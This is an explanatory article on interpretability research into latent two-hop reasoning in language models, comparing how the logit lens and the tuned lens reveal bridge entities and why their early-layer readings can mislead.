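By the chain rule, the rate of change in step 3 is the dot product of the gradients of the two scores. The test therefore counts how often the direction that makes the bridge entity more readable also makes the answers more consistent. In a model with random weights, this happened half the time, as expected. The test considers only the sign of the rate of change, so an extremely small effect can count as a success. Later experiments swap one entity for another to see whether the answer changes.

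The peak frequencies were 0.64 for the 7B model, 0.65 for 13B and 0.61 for 70B. The peak passed 0.8 for ten of the 52 types in the 7B model, seven in 13B and five in 70B, so if anything the evidence became weaker with size. Yang and colleagues link this to an earlier finding that larger models improve faster at recalling single facts than at combining them.

The peaks occur at layer 30 of the 7B model, layer 14 of the 13B model and layer 40 of the 70B model, with no clear pattern. In the 7B model, a change at layer 30 can reach the end of the prompt only through the attention part of layer 31, the last layer. This leaves very little computation for looking up a person's mother. The effect at layer 30 may be due to something simpler, such as a general shift toward names of the right kind.

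Two further checks gave similar frequencies. Yang and colleagues replaced the consistency score with the log-probability of the correct answer, using the 17,231 prompts whose one-hop versions all three models completed correctly. The peaks were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.59. They also compared 9,734 prompts where every model got the one-hop question right with 9,734 where every model got it wrong, keeping the mix of types equal. The peaks were 0.62, 0.65 and 0.62 for the first group and 0.65, 0.65 and 0.61 for the second.

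The last result has two possible explanations. The two groups could look alike because a model may use false stored information as consistently as true information. They could also look alike because the test mostly detects a general effect unrelated to stored facts about the bridge entity. The consistency score can't separate these explanations because it doesn't measure what information the model has stored.

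Three models of one family are also too few to support a general law about size. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) concludes that language models are clearly capable of two-hop reasoning without written steps, but that it is unclear how this ability changes with size. Newer models can chain lookups. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, Claude Opus 4.5 made two and three hops perfectly when the prompt included tables of all the facts and repeated them, but this meant the model did not have to recall anything.

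### Both hops together

Finally, Yang and colleagues counted the prompts that passed both tests at the same layer. If each test were an independent coin flip, a quarter of the prompts would pass both. The last column of each pair below is the product of the two tests' peak frequencies, which is roughly the frequency expected if the tests were independent.

| Model | Both, entity substitution | Product | Both, relation substitution | Product |
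|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 13B | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 70B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

All the joint frequencies are well above 0.25, but none is much above the corresponding product. The products are slightly too high as a baseline because the separate peaks come from different layers. Even so, there is little sign that the second hop succeeds more often when the first does. If the models answered some prompts through the bridge entity and the rest by other means, we would expect the two successes to occur together more often.

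Some prompt types had much higher joint frequencies. For the national anthem of the country with a given capital or president, the paper reports values between 0.66 and 0.82 across models and substitutions. According to the abstract, the two-hop route is used in more than 80% of the prompts of certain types. The threshold for that claim was a joint frequency of 0.64 (0.8 squared), and at most 12 of the 52 types passed it.

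Yang and colleagues suggest that their figures may be a lower bound, because they tested one token and one layer at a time and a model could spread the computation over several. This is reasonable for the second hop, but the first-hop figures could also be too high, since associations and guessable answers can produce successes without any reasoning.

### What a relative measure protects against

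*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had already found the logit lens unreliable by then, partly because models may represent the same feature differently at different layers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these problems but argue that the effect is minimal because their aim was to study the model's internal dynamics as they are, not to get accurate predictions from early layers. This argument is not very convincing, since a distorted reading is a problem for both purposes. The design of the first-hop test is a better defense.

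Suppose the lens adds 3 to the logit for "Stevie" at layer 12 on every prompt. "Stevie" will then rank too high, and a fixed cutoff will produce false successes. Comparing two prompts at layer 12 removes this error, because both logits contain the extra 3 and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much a constant can change absolute ranks, though it compares two lenses rather than two prompts. Both lenses added the same bias term to their scores, and this term was correlated with how common each token is. Removing it moved the logit lens's rank at the lowest layer from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, but the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

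Comparing prompts does not fully protect the result even from a constant lens error. The entity recall score is a log-probability, so it also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. If the lens exaggerates another word that is more prominent after "Thriller" than after "Superstition", the score for "Stevie" will be lower after "Thriller", even if the logit for "Stevie" is the same in both prompts.

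Comparisons between layers lack this protection, because the distortion can differ from layer to layer. In the 7B model, the frequency for entity substitution rises with depth. This may be because the model recalls the singer more strongly in later layers, or because the lens decodes those layers better. The order in which words become readable also does not reliably show the order of the hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* found that the final answer can become readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, and attributed this partly to context that builds up across the prompt's tokens.

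The same problem affects comparisons between models. The lens may suit one model better than another, so part of the rise from 0.63 to 0.76 under relation substitution could be due to the lens. The rise from 0.71 to 0.78 under entity substitution can't be, because the lens is exact at the last layer. In studies such as *Through a Compressed Lens*, a lower score after compression could mean that the model recalls less or that the lens works less well on the compressed model.

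A relative measure also cannot distinguish a resolved first hop from an association. Relation substitution helps, but "the singer of 'Superstition'" may raise the score for Stevie Wonder more than "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" does just because the words "singer" and "Stevie" often occur together. Ruling this out would require varying both parts of the description and showing that only the right combination raises the score.

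Finally, the lens may miss the entity. Shi tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,302 books and other works whose authors it could name. At the end of a prompt such as "*Ubik* was written by", the logit lens ranked the author in the top ten for 78% of the works at layer 26. At the end of the description in "The person who wrote *Ubik* died in", it ranked the author in the top ten for no more than 0.1% at any layer from 8 to 26. Yet the model answered 27% of 758 two-hop questions correctly. Some of those answers may have come from shortcuts, but the model may also represent the author at the end of the description in a form that the logit lens does not translate into a name. A relative measure can detect an author who moves from rank 20,000 to rank 5,000, but not one whose representation has no effect on the lens score for the name. For such an author, the frequency would be close to 0.5, as it would if the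 model had never made the first hop.

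## Why is the raw logit lens unreliable in early layers, and what does the tuned lens correct?

Below the top layer, the logit lens applies the model's output step to an unfinished vector. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues identified several ways this goes wrong and designed the tuned lens to correct them. The tuned lens predicts a model's next word much better than the logit lens, but their tests did not cover words like "Texas" that a model may use without outputting them.

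### What the logit lens leaves out

Let h be the hidden state after layer ℓ of a model with L layers. The remaining layers add the updates u_{ℓ+1} to u_L, so the model's final logits are

W · norm(h + u_{ℓ+1} + … + u_L)

The logit lens computes W · norm(h). In other words, it sets all the later updates to zero.

Leaving out a single layer's update usually does little harm. When Belrose and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only the first proved crucial, and removing any other made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse. But the logit lens applied after layer 10 leaves out 22 updates at once, and their effects can add up. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly in the direction that improves the prediction.

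The logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but shows little in EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried a version that keeps the last layer's update and drops only the updates between that layer and the one being read. This helped only partly, and on a sample text the output was still uninterpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

### Errors that are the same for every prompt

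Some of what the later layers add may be the same for almost any text. Because the logit lens leaves out the average of their combined updates, its logit for each word is off by roughly the same amount on every prompt. If the later layers usually lower the logit for "Texas", the lens will rank the word too high at this layer on every prompt, or too low if they usually raise it.

Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of bias by averaging each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens (q) and once for the model's final output (p). With an unbiased lens, the two averages would be the same for every token v. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical:

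D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log₂ [p(v) / q(v)]

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer's update included, so it gave a typical predicted token 16 to 32 times too little probability. By contrast, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models tested, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits, or a factor of about 1.005.

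Such a bias also makes changes between layers hard to interpret. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that others can predict. The logit lens's readings do, because someone who knows which words it underrates at a given layer can predict that those words will tend to rise later. If the lens underrates "Texas" by a lot at layer 10 and only a little at layer 20, the word will tend to rise between these layers even on prompts about Paris. The same rise on the Dallas prompt is therefore not evidence of a first hop.

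Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, examined which tokens the bias favors by running Pythia-6.9B on Wikipedia passages and grouping the top token at each layer by how common it is. The ten most common tokens make up about a third of the model's final predictions. In early layers, however, the logit lens's top token was usually not among the 1,000 most common. This is probably because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of less common tokens, so even a nearly meaningless ranking would usually put one of them first. A good or bad rank for the bridge entity in these layers may therefore be little more than chance.

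A bias can also determine which of two plausible words ranks higher. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applied lenses to image patches in a model with an added vision component. On six pictures with cats but no dogs, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cats' patches until about layer 45. A high rank for "dog" on a picture of a dog would therefore have meant little at those layers. The paper subtracted the rate of false "dog" readings from the rate of correct ones, and the difference fell to zero near layer 25 and again at layers 41 to 43.

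### A few oversized numbers

Hidden states often have a few entries that vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two of these outlier dimensions, and they dominate the statistics of the hidden states from that layer on.

Unusually large entries in a hidden state can affect the logit lens through the normalization step. Suppose a hidden state has 1,600 entries, all of size 1 except for one of size 100. The large entry raises the root mean square from 1 to 2.7, so normalization shrinks the other entries to about 0.37. This alone would not change the ranking of the words. But the large entry is still about 37 after normalization, so even with a small weight in the unembedding matrix, it could outweigh everything that distinguishes "Texas" from "Florida".

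The model may avoid this problem if its later layers reduce the large entry before the output step, but the logit lens skips those layers. Comparing two prompts at the same layer would cancel a constant bias, but it does not reliably cancel this error because the size of an outlier can differ from prompt to prompt. Belrose and colleagues suggest that outliers could make the logit lens look worse than it should, but they did not measure how much of its error comes from outliers.

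### Directions that change between layers

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens assumes that a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. If "Texas" has a different direction at layer 10, the lens can miss a strong representation of Texas and give a high rank to another word whose output direction happens to match.

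Belrose and colleagues looked for such changes in the covariance matrices of Pythia 12B's hidden states. A covariance matrix records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. They compared every pair of layers by flattening each layer's matrix into a vector and computing the cosine similarity between the two vectors. With the outlier dimensions removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. The final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, which is especially bad for the logit lens because it treats every layer like the final one.

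This evidence for changing directions is indirect. The covariances of early and late hidden states would also differ if every concept kept the same direction but early states contained more information about the current word and late ones more about the next word. The drift shows that the logit lens receives vectors unlike those its output step normally handles, but not that the model has changed the direction that represents "Texas".

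### Echoes of the input

Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top word was often the token the model had just read. At the token "Dallas", such a lens would rank "Dallas" first. This would push "Texas" down by only one place, but "Dallas" could take most of the probability. The lens could also produce a false hit if "Texas" and "Dallas" have similar output directions, since "Texas" may then rank well just because the hidden state still resembles the word "Dallas".

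Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, link the echo to tied matrices in Mamba, a family of non-transformer language models. A model with tied matrices uses the same matrix to turn tokens into starting vectors and to turn final vectors into scores, so the starting vector for "Dallas" tends to give "Dallas" a high score. In the smallest Mamba they illustrate, even the tuned lens showed the input tokens in early layers.

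Tied matrices can't fully explain why the logit lens echoes the input token in early layers, because GPT-2 has them too. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens almost never ranked the input token first in GPT-2, even in early layers. The token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, though the rare word "plasma" stayed unusually high. Researchers therefore need to check each model for echoes before they interpret early ranks at the city token.

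### Adding a bias, then a change of basis

The tuned lens corrects the hidden state before the logit lens reads it. The first correction replaces the missing updates with a constant vector b for each layer, instead of with zero:

LogitLens(h + b)

This can remove an error that is the same for every prompt. To correct for changing directions as well, Belrose and colleagues multiply the hidden state by a matrix A, also specific to the layer:

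TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The matrix A can rotate the hidden state and stretch some directions while shrinking others, including the outliers. A and b form the translator for that layer.

A small example shows why the bias alone is not enough. Suppose that hidden states have only two entries, and leave out normalization. The output scores are

- the first entry for "Texas",
- the second entry for "Florida", and
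- minus the first entry for "Ohio".

The prompts "Dallas is in the state of" and "Tampa is in the state of" can each be completed directly with a state. At the top layer, their hidden states are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the model correctly answers "Texas" and "Florida". At a middle layer, the hidden states are the same vectors rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise, (−1, 3) and (−3, 1).

| | Dallas prompt | Tampa prompt |
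|---|---|---|
| Model's final scores | Texas 3, Florida 1, Ohio −3 | Florida 3, Texas 1, Ohio −1 |
| Logit lens at the middle layer | Florida 3, Ohio 1, Texas −1 | Ohio 3, Florida 1, Texas −3 |
| With the bias b = (4, 0) | Texas 3, Florida 3, Ohio −3 | Texas 1, Florida 1, Ohio −1 |
| With the matrix A | Texas 3, Florida 1, Ohio −3 | Florida 3, Texas 1, Ohio −1 |

The logit lens gives the wrong state on both prompts, although the middle layer has all the necessary information. The later layers add (4, −2) on the Dallas prompt and (4, 2) on the Tampa prompt, an average of (4, 0). Using this average as the bias b rules out Ohio but leaves Texas and Florida tied. No other bias works either, because the first entry of b must exceed the second by more than 4 to rank Texas above Florida on the Dallas prompt, but by less than 4 to rank Florida above Texas on the Tampa prompt.

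The matrix that undoes the rotation turns any vector (x, y) into (y, −x). It turns (−1, 3) into (3, 1) and (−3, 1) into (1, 3), so both answers are correct without a bias.

The same example shows that a lens can get much closer to the model's output without distinguishing prompts any better. On the Dallas prompt, the KL divergence between the final distribution and the lens's distribution is 4.7 bits for the logit lens. With the bias, it falls to 0.5 bits, but the lens still doesn't distinguish Texas from Florida. With the matrix, the divergence is zero.

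### Training the translators

Nobody knows in advance which rotation or shift a real model needs, so Belrose and colleagues find A and b by training. They keep the model fixed and adjust each layer's translator to minimize the average of

D_KL(final distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution)

over many tokens of ordinary text. The target is the model's own prediction, not the word that actually comes next in the text. If the model would wrongly answer "Houston", the tuned lens does best by predicting "Houston" too. This gives the translators no incentive to learn facts that the model doesn't know.

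Each translator starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, so training starts from the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) writes the same correction as h + Wh + b, where W starts at zero and is not the unembedding matrix. A penalty on large weights in W keeps the translator close to the identity unless the data justify a change.

Belrose and colleagues trained the translators for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens. Where possible, they took the text from the validation set of the model's original training data and split that set into separate parts for training and evaluation. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, they used the validation set of the Pile, a large public text collection. Training a full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

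The tuned lens keeps the model's unembedding matrix and learns only a translator for each layer, which is applied before that matrix. For the largest GPT-2, each translator has about 2.6 million parameters, while a new unembedding matrix would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding matrix for each layer required more steps and larger batches and often gave worse predictions.

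### Better predictions at every layer

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. It had much lower bias than the logit lens and much lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a distribution predicts the next token. Its results also varied less between independently trained Pythia models. Paulo and colleagues later found that the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of Mamba and RWKV, two alternatives to transformers.

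*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives figures for a 12-layer language model, based on 204,800 tokens. The table shows how often each lens ranked the actual next token first.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens is more accurate than the logit lens at every layer before the last, but its early accuracy is still far below the final 39%. Most of the correct predictions therefore depend on computation in later layers, or at least on information that an affine map can't extract. Searching all layers for a hit is also risky. The tuned lens ranked the correct token first at some layer for 47% of tokens, but the model's final prediction was correct for only 39%. For at least 8% of tokens, then, the correct token ranked first at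 an earlier layer but not in the final prediction.

Some of the tuned lens's improvement in early layers comes from predicting common words. Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of its top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B. Averaged over many passages, the tuned lens's probabilities matched the model's final probabilities, while the logit lens gave common words far too little probability. The tuned lens reduces this bias, but even a lens that always predicted "the" would be right about 4% to 5% of the time on Wikipedia text.

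Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the training objective favors common words because they contribute so much to the loss. They retrained the tuned lens with the contribution of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top word in early layers. They conclude that early hidden states do contain guesses based on word frequency. Alternatively, the bias vector may raise common words as a group, so that "the" benefits from training on similar words.

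A finding in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this second explanation more plausible. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias vector, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave almost the same distributions. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in these layers. The lens does still use h in the sum h + b, but the correction b is the same for every prompt. As in the Texas and Florida example, such a correction can improve the average prediction without recovering any hidden information about a particular prompt.

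In early layers, the two lenses therefore misrank the bridge entity in different ways. The logit lens may rank "Texas" below thousands of rare tokens for no meaningful reason. The tuned lens gives high ranks to common tokens such as "the" and "of", so the rank of "Texas" may mostly reflect how common the word is.

### Using a translator elsewhere

A translator trained on one layer usually works on neighboring layers too. Belrose and colleagues applied translators from Pythia 12B to layers they weren't trained on and measured how much worse the predictions became. Predictions worsened only a little on nearby layers and more where the covariances differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between covariance similarity and the drop in prediction quality. Moving a translator from a layer with the outlier dimensions to a layer without them worsened predictions more than the reverse. These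 results support the view that covariance drift and outliers matter for decoding, but they don't show what happens to any single concept.

Translators can also work on a model after further training. Belrose and colleagues applied LLaMA 13B's translators to Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, using Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. Compared with translators trained on Vicuna itself, the LLaMA translators' divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher on general text and not significantly different on chat conversations. A researcher can therefore use the same translators to compare the bridge entity's rank before and after fine-tuning, which rules out retraining the lens as the cause of any change.

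The tuned lens works much less well on images. *LatentLens* tested four pairs of language models and image encoders and counted how often the words decoded from image patches made sense. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one pair and did worse for the other three. For OLMo with the CLIP encoder, it helped in early layers but lost 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. One likely reason is that the next-token distribution at an image patch contains little information about what the patch shows, so training the lens to match that distribution is a poor way to teach it to decode the patch.

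### Does the lens rely on the same features as the model?

A learned lens could achieve good predictions from clues that the model itself doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions in the hidden state that matter most to a lens and then checks whether they matter to the model. It has four steps:

1. Find the direction v whose removal changes the lens's output the most on average, measured by KL divergence. This average change is the direction's influence on the lens.
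2. Find the most influential direction at right angles to v, then the most influential one at right angles to both, and so on.
3. Remove each direction in turn from the model's own hidden states, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure the change in the final output.
4. Compare the influence of each direction on the lens with its influence on the model.

Removing a direction here means setting the hidden state's component along it to its average value. If h̄ is the average hidden state and v has length 1, the new hidden state is

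h + [v · (h̄ − h)] v

Setting the component to zero could be misleading. Suppose a component's value is always close to 50. It carries no information about the prompt, but later layers may depend on that constant, and changing it to zero could disrupt them.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model, so the lens was not relying on information that the model doesn't use. The reverse was less clear, because even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. So the model uses some information that hardly affects the lens, and this could include a bridge entity.

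A second test checked whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to changes in the hidden state. For example, a change that makes "dog" more likely under the lens should also make it more likely in the final output. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from a different text. They then compared how the lens's and the model's log-probabilities changed, giving less weight to rare words. The changes agreed more closely in later layers, and at every layer the tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat better than the logit lens did.

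Gupta and colleagues used a causal experiment to check the timing that the tuned lens suggests. They gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question, but replaced a hidden state with one from a question whose answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with A, B, C or D when the replacement was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a late layer. The change occurred at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the allowed answers at the top, so in this case the tuned lens rank correctly indicated when the model had narrowed down its output.

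Training history gives a weaker check. For each question, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing with the point in training after which the model's answer stopped changing. Questions that took longer to learn tended to need more layers. This correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, it was 0.41 with the tuned lens and −0.10 with the logit lens.

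All these tests concern what the model will output. The perplexity and bias results compare the lens with the final distribution or the next word, and the causal tests measure changes in the final distribution. None of them checks whether the lens can find a known intermediate step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, similarly describes the tuned lens as designed mainly to show what a model is likely to predict, not what it is computing.

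This difference doesn't matter on the prompt "Dallas is in the state of", because the state is also the next word. But on "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the training objective rewards a translator for showing "Austin", not "Texas". In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens was worse than even the logit lens at recovering unspoken intermediates.

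## How does the tuned lens change where the first hop appears resolved?

The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final next-word distribution. An ideal tuned lens would therefore score "Texas" only as a candidate for the next word, however clearly the hidden state encoded it. The tuned lens can show the first hop earlier than the logit lens does, later, or not at all, even though the model's computation is the same.

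### The readout with the lowest loss

Suppose the lens could be any function of the hidden state, instead of a matrix and a bias. Let h be a token's hidden state at one layer, p the model's final distribution at that token, and q the distribution the lens gives for h. The loss for this token is D_KL(p ‖ q).

The same h can occur in several texts with different final distributions, because later layers also bring in information from earlier tokens. The lens depends only on h, so it has to give the same q for all these texts. If p̄ is the average of their final distributions, the average loss is

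average of D_KL(p ‖ p̄) + D_KL(p̄ ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on q, so no lens can reduce it. The second term is zero if q = p̄ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the readout q equals p̄, the average final next-token distribution given the hidden state.

Two texts almost never produce exactly the same hidden state. But a lens of limited form treats similar states alike, so the average is effectively over similar states. A lens that could treat every state as unique would do best by repeating the model's final answer at every layer where the state identifies the text.

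In an invented example, a middle-layer hidden state at the last token of the Dallas prompt, "is", encodes Texas and the fact that the question asks for a capital, but nothing about Austin, which later layers have yet to look up. Two texts lead to this same state. One has a few solved examples before the question, and the model's final output gives Austin a probability of 0.90 and Texas 0.02. The other has no examples, and the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.10. The ideal tuned lens outputs the averages, 0.80 and 0.06, so it ranks "Austin" first even though the state encodes Texas and not Austin. Swapping the two averages so that "Texas" ranks first would better reflect what the state encodes, but it would raise the loss by 2.8 bits.

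Zahedi and colleagues found that on the real prompt, the logit lens and the J-lens both show the state before the capital at this token. They did not use a tuned lens, which could equally show the capital first.

The 0.06 for Texas is the average probability that the model will mistakenly answer "Texas", not a measure of how reliably it makes the first hop. A more capable model could identify Texas just as well and almost never output it. Its average for Texas might be 0.0001, and "Texas" would rank below "Houston", "San Antonio" and many other words. By this measure, Gemma-3-4B-it, which often gave the bridge entity as its answer, might look better at the first hop than a model that got every question right.

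At the token "Dallas", the prompt's next word is "is", but the model may predict a comma. Suppose that the average final distribution for states like this one is 0.50 for a comma, 0.15 for "is" and 0.002 for "Texas". The ideal tuned lens would give these probabilities. The 0.002 would come from texts that write "Dallas Texas" without a comma. If the next layer encoded Texas much more strongly but did not change the next-word prediction, the rank of "Texas" would stay the same.

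The ideal readout also need not pass through the bridge entity at the middle layers. Before the first attention step, the hidden state at "is" contains nothing about the earlier words, so the readout averages over everything that can follow "is", such as "a", "the" and "not". At the top layer, the readout is the model's actual output. The objective trains each layer's readout to get as close as it can to "Austin", so predicting "Texas" at a middle layer would only add to the loss.

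This matters because hidden states contain more than the next-word prediction. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of letters from simple random processes. Each process moves between a few hidden conditions and emits a letter at every step. An optimal predictor has to track how probable each condition is.

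In one process with three conditions, a certain letter has a probability of 36.9% under the first condition, 52.4% under the second and zero under the third. A predictor that assigns all its probability to the first condition gives this letter a 36.9% chance, as does one that assigns 70.4% to the second and 29.6% to the third. An ideal tuned lens could not distinguish the two, because they make the same prediction for the next letter. Yet for three of the four families of processes, a linear readout recovered the probabilities of the conditions from the models' hidden states better than the next-letter probabilities alone would allow. The bridge entity at "Dallas" could likewise be stored as information that the model uses later but that hardly affects the next word.

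### What a matrix and a bias can do

A real translator is only an affine map, so it can't learn the ideal readout exactly. But it can still skip the bridge entity, because addition is sometimes enough to make the second hop. Suppose that one part of the hidden state encodes Texas and another encodes the request for a capital. Leaving out normalization and the bias, the lens adds up their contributions to each logit:

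| | Texas | Austin | Houston | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the part that encodes Texas | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the part that encodes "capital" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The first part alone ranks "Texas" first, and the second doesn't distinguish "Austin" from "Sacramento". Together they rank "Austin" first. If these four words were the whole vocabulary, "Austin" would get 61% and "Texas" 22%. The model itself might not combine the two parts until ten layers later.

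Training the lens on the model's own predictions keeps it from learning facts that the model doesn't encode. But the model does encode the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, so a translator can lower its training loss by using that link before the model has used it.

"Texas" stays in second place in the example because the same translator is applied to all text at its layer. In ordinary text, a hidden state that encodes Texas often comes shortly before the word "Texas", so it makes sense for the translator to raise that word's score. Two-hop questions are far too rare to have much effect on this. The penalty on large weights also keeps the translator close to the logit lens. A real tuned lens can therefore leave the bridge entity at a lower rank where an ideal one would drop it altogether.

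Compared with the logit lens, the first hop can then appear

- **earlier**, if the model stores Texas in a rotated form that the matrix corrects. The same can happen for worse reasons, such as a bias vector that favors common names or a model that often outputs the bridge entity by mistake.
- **later**, if likely next words keep "Texas" below the cutoff until a layer where the model encodes it very strongly.
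- **skipped**, if "Austin" or a punctuation mark takes over before "Texas" ever passes the cutoff.

The cutoff can determine which of these outcomes appears. A lens that gives the totals in the table ranks "Texas" second. Under a top-five rule, the first hop counts as resolved at this layer, but under a top-one rule the model seems to have reached "Austin" without resolving the first hop.

### From Mars to red

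*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the most detailed comparison of the lenses on real prompts. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbers the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In one prompt, Mars is the unspoken middle step and "red" is the answer. The logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onward.

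Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens shows "red" at layer 38 because it is "too good at its job". In their view, it predicts from early signals what kind of word the answer will be, then shows the most likely word of that kind, and red is a very common color. The hidden state at layer 38 may indicate only that the answer is a color, and the J-lens shows the word "color" in the first layers where its output is readable. Someone who used only the tuned lens might therefore conclude that the model has computed the answer by layer 38 and never represents Mars.

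This explanation is plausible, but one prompt can't confirm it. The model might also have a direct association between the wording of the question and "red", like the direct route from Dallas to Austin. A matching question about a planet of another color would help distinguish between these explanations. If the tuned lens ranked "red" first at layer 38 there too, it would be predicting "red" from the type of answer. If it ranked the other planet's color first, the hidden state would already contain enough information to identify the answer, although the lens might still be what combines that information.

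On four of the five other prompts in this comparison, the top words of the tuned lens were also predictions of what comes next or close to it. In the middle of a protein sequence, it ranked the next letter first, and on a poem and a face drawn with keyboard characters, it ranked whitespace first. On a multilingual prompt, it gave the model's answer, while the logit lens showed "opposite" and then "big" or "large". The intermediate words "Mars", "big" and "nine" (a step in a mental calculation) did appear in the tuned lens at lower ranks in some layers. Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the weaknesses of the two older lenses, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

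Their quantitative test is better evidence. They collected six sets of prompts for which the model has to work out a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word:

- questions with several hops
- associations
- multilingual prompts
- arithmetic that depends on the order of operations
- poetry
- text with typos

For each prompt, one token chosen in advance was read, and the normalized area under the pass@k curve was computed. The tuned lens scored below the logit lens overall, and the J-lens scored highest on all six sets.

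The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts, where the next token at the readout position was a period or a line break. This is what the derivation predicts. On a question with several hops, the next word depends on the intermediate concept, so representing that concept can help predict the word. Before a period, the prediction is almost the same whatever the concept is.

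Pass@k takes the best rank across layers, so a lens that showed each concept ten layers late would still have received full credit. Timing alone therefore doesn't explain these failures. However, the test has no control entities, so part of any lens's score could come from words that rank well on many prompts.

### Layers where the bias does the work

The apparent timing of the first hop is least informative in layers 0 to 33 of Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from its bias vector. A bias alone can help this much because the best prediction that ignores the hidden state is the average final distribution over all text, in which words like "the" and "of" rank highest. The tuned lens seems to produce something close to this distribution in early layers.

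If "Texas" ranked 900 in such a layer on the Dallas prompt, it might rank about 900 on a prompt about Paris too. A common bridge entity could then pass a loose cutoff at the first layer, while a rare one could not pass until the lens's output began to depend on the prompt. In both cases, the first layer at which the entity passes would be weak evidence of when the model made the first hop. An equally common control entity would reveal the problem, since its rank would be similar to the bridge entity's.

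From about layer 62 to layer 92, the logit lens's readings moved closer to those of the J-lens, while the tuned lens's readings remained different from both. The three lenses agreed only in the last few layers, where they all show the next word. In this model, the tuned lens therefore seems to hide intermediate steps even at depths where the uncorrected logit lens can show them.

The template lens has the same fault in early layers, which suggests that the fault comes from fitting a lens to imminent output rather than from a detail specific to the tuned lens.

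### An elephant that the tuned lens misses

The same team developed the J-lens, so an independent comparison is useful. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) tested four models that produce both text and images. They used sixteen two-hop questions such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", where the bridge entity is the elephant. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly without naming the bridge entity.

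Braun and colleagues counted a success if the first token of the object's name was in the top ten. The table shows the results at the best token and layer after the description of the object.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Show-o2 | 7 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 13 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

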